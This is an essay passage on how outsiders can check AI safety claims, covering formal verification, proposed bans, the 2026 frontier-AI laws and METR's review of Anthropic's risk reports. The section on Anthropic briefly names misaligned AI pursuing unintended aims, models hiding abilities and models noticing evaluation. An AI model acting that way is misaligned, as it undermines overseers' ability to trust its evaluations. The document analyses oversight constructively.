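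Nimrod had an operator, an author, a reviewer and an independent adviser, but they all held the same belief. An assessor's approval is evidence only if the assessor would probably have objected to a bad argument. To do that, the assessor needs time, expertise and access to the underlying data, and it helps if the assessor loses nothing by objecting.

### Can outsiders contest a formal model?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications and assumptions make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and other outsiders can inspect and dispute them. The argument is strongest when the theorem contains a quantity that an outsider can change. In the tank example from the first section, the cut-off depends on the largest sensor error. Suppose the manufacturer assumes the sensor is at most 3 units off, and a regulator thinks it could be 6. The regulator can work out that the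 cut-off must drop from 92 to 89 without repeating the proof or persuading the manufacturer. Successful test runs offer no comparable way to see what follows if one assumption is wrong.

Few people can read a formal model of anything complicated. VIPER was a small processor, and only specialists could tell which part of its proof was missing. A world model for an AI that manages an electricity grid would be far longer than the formal model of VIPER, and many of the people able to understand it might work for the developer or hope to. Everyone else would depend on a summary in ordinary language, but the verifier checks the formula, which may not mean what readers of the summary think. The users and developers of IronFleet discovered this with "linearizability".

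People who cannot read a formula can still judge its consequences. A panel of citizens could consider a hundred cases, such as whether an AI that recommends amputation has harmed the patient, and specialists could check whether the formal specification gives the same answers. A disagreement would mean either that the formula is wrong or that the panel had not thought of something. This method works for specifications because people know what they want to avoid, but it works much less well for world models, since a majority vote cannot establish how a power grid responds to a heat wave.

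Critics also worry that whoever chooses the model determines the result. An engineer can prove that the outdoor tank never overflows by assuming light rain, but not if the model allows for a cloudburst. Without lying about anything, a manufacturer could try several models and submit the one that makes the proof work. Medicines regulators deal with a related problem by expecting companies to state, before a trial begins, how they will measure success. An AI regulator could similarly set the conditions that a world model must cover before the developer starts on the proof, or ask a critic to choose some of them.

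A standards body can help by listing the questions every developer must answer, as IEEE 2846 does for self-driving cars. Members of such bodies often come from the companies concerned, which brings useful expertise but is also a reason not to let these bodies decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Bans and provable contracts

Tegmark's proposal to ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds would require developers to show that a system's danger is below a stated level, whereas at present critics who want to stop a system have to show that it is dangerous. If nobody could calculate a credible bound, the system would remain illegal.

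A bound on the risk is informative only if its assumptions are reasonable, so the ban would also need a rule about the assumptions. For example, it could require the regulator's own bound on the risk, which includes its doubts about the assumptions, to be below the limit.

Tegmark's comparison with medicines also has limits. A medicines regulator can estimate how many patients will suffer a side effect because thousands of people have taken the medicine in trials. No trial can show how often an AI causes a catastrophe that nobody survives. An estimate of that risk would have to come from modelling, so an AI regulator would need more expertise in judging such modelling than a medicines agency usually needs.

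Under Omohundro's provable contracts, secure hardware would block any action that breaks a formal rule, so a company could not quietly make an exception when a competitor gets ahead. This would be an advantage over voluntary commitments, but it would also give great power to whoever writes the rule and whoever is allowed to change it.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that changes could require a vote, which leaves open who votes. If only the manufacturers of DNA synthesisers may vote on the list of permitted sequences, the people a released virus would infect have no say. A worldwide vote would include them, but it would be slow, and hardly any voters could tell a vaccine's sequence from a toxin's. A more practical contract might let a biosafety board add sequences quickly while requiring a public body's consent to weaken the rule itself. Although every exception gives an attacker another target,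 the contract would also need an emergency procedure, because people could die in an epidemic if the machines could not make an unlisted vaccine.

### What the law requires of frontier AI

No law in force in late 2026 comes close to Tegmark's ban. The main American laws on the most powerful AI models are state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarise them. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) describes the European Commission's new powers.

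| Law | Date | Main duties of the largest developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
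| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents | The Commission may evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

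None of these laws sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm. California's sets only the size of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could contribute to such an event, and it chooses the thresholds itself. The law would permit a framework with a formal proof, a list of tests or an argument in ordinary language.

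None of the four requires a full list of assumptions either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign as one way to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest. A company that signs must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It may estimate the risks in words instead of numbers.

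California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is close to the justification reading of "provably safe", because a sincere belief isn't enough. A court may therefore have to decide whether a developer's assumptions were reasonable. A judge might have faced a similar question in the VIPER case in 1991.

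The audits in Illinois could matter more than the published frameworks, depending on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer followed its framework, a company that carefully follows a weak framework will pass. An auditor who could also question the framework's thresholds would be closer to a regulator reviewing a safety case.

### A developer's estimate under outside review

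Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a voluntary safety case for AI. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the list of dangers omits nothing important. The designers at Thule made the same assumption without writing it down. Another section lists ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models have more hidden abilities, or realise more often that they are being evaluated, than the company believes.

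The headings express the conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which are hard to combine. A reader who wants to work out the overall risk has to guess whether "very unlikely" means one in 20 or one in 10,000. The report also includes a review that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote of the assessment. The review may find mistakes, but it can't count as independent when the question is whether the company's models can be trusted.

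Anthropic tracks how much AI is speeding up its own research, because dangers could grow faster than people can respond if each model helps build a more capable one. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which this speedup becomes a particular concern. According to SiliconANGLE, the August report defined the threshold as twice the pace of progress before AI sped it up, and concluded, with less confidence than before, that the company had not reached it. Anthropic chose the threshold, revised it after its previous report and decided whether it had crossed it.

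Anthropic did let outsiders examine its reasoning. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review finding that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, so the criticism had some effect.

METR saw a private version of the August report that was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the company's own figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.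 METR thought the public wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but objects that Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the decision was.

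METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, went further. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

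The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2 depends on the rule for handling doubt. If the threshold counts as crossed only once the data show a factor above 2, Anthropic had not crossed it. If it counts as crossed until the data rule this out, Anthropic had. A developer that writes its own policy can choose either rule. Dalrymple and colleagues' principle that developers must demonstrate safety favours the second.

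Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold also depends on how the threshold is defined. METR's rough judgement was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in October. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic could then be said to have reached the threshold if it is defined by the overall pace, but not if only AI's contribution counts.

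On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, in which Anthropic states that it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it has observed from current models. The previous version had said that the company "may imminently meet" it. In the document describing Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the amendment, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the amendment is about where the research is heading and the earlier document is about a single model.

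The timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, since the company already expected to reach the threshold soon. It makes sense to base an early warning on an expectation, because a warning after the event is of little use. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than an observed speed-up, which anyone with enough data can verify. To check the forecast, they need access to the unreleased models' results and the company's reasons for expecting more.

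METR had much of that access, but its readers did not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that from August to October METR received scores for unreleased models, internal measurements and interviews with about 15 staff members. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

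These terms were better than those of an earlier review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not do so or redact anything. Still, a reader cannot learn much from a series of favourable reviews if the company could have suppressed the unfavourable ones.

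Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Nuclear and aviation regulators routinely read confidential designs. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. Thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full METR report, which would let people Anthropic did not choose examine the evidence.
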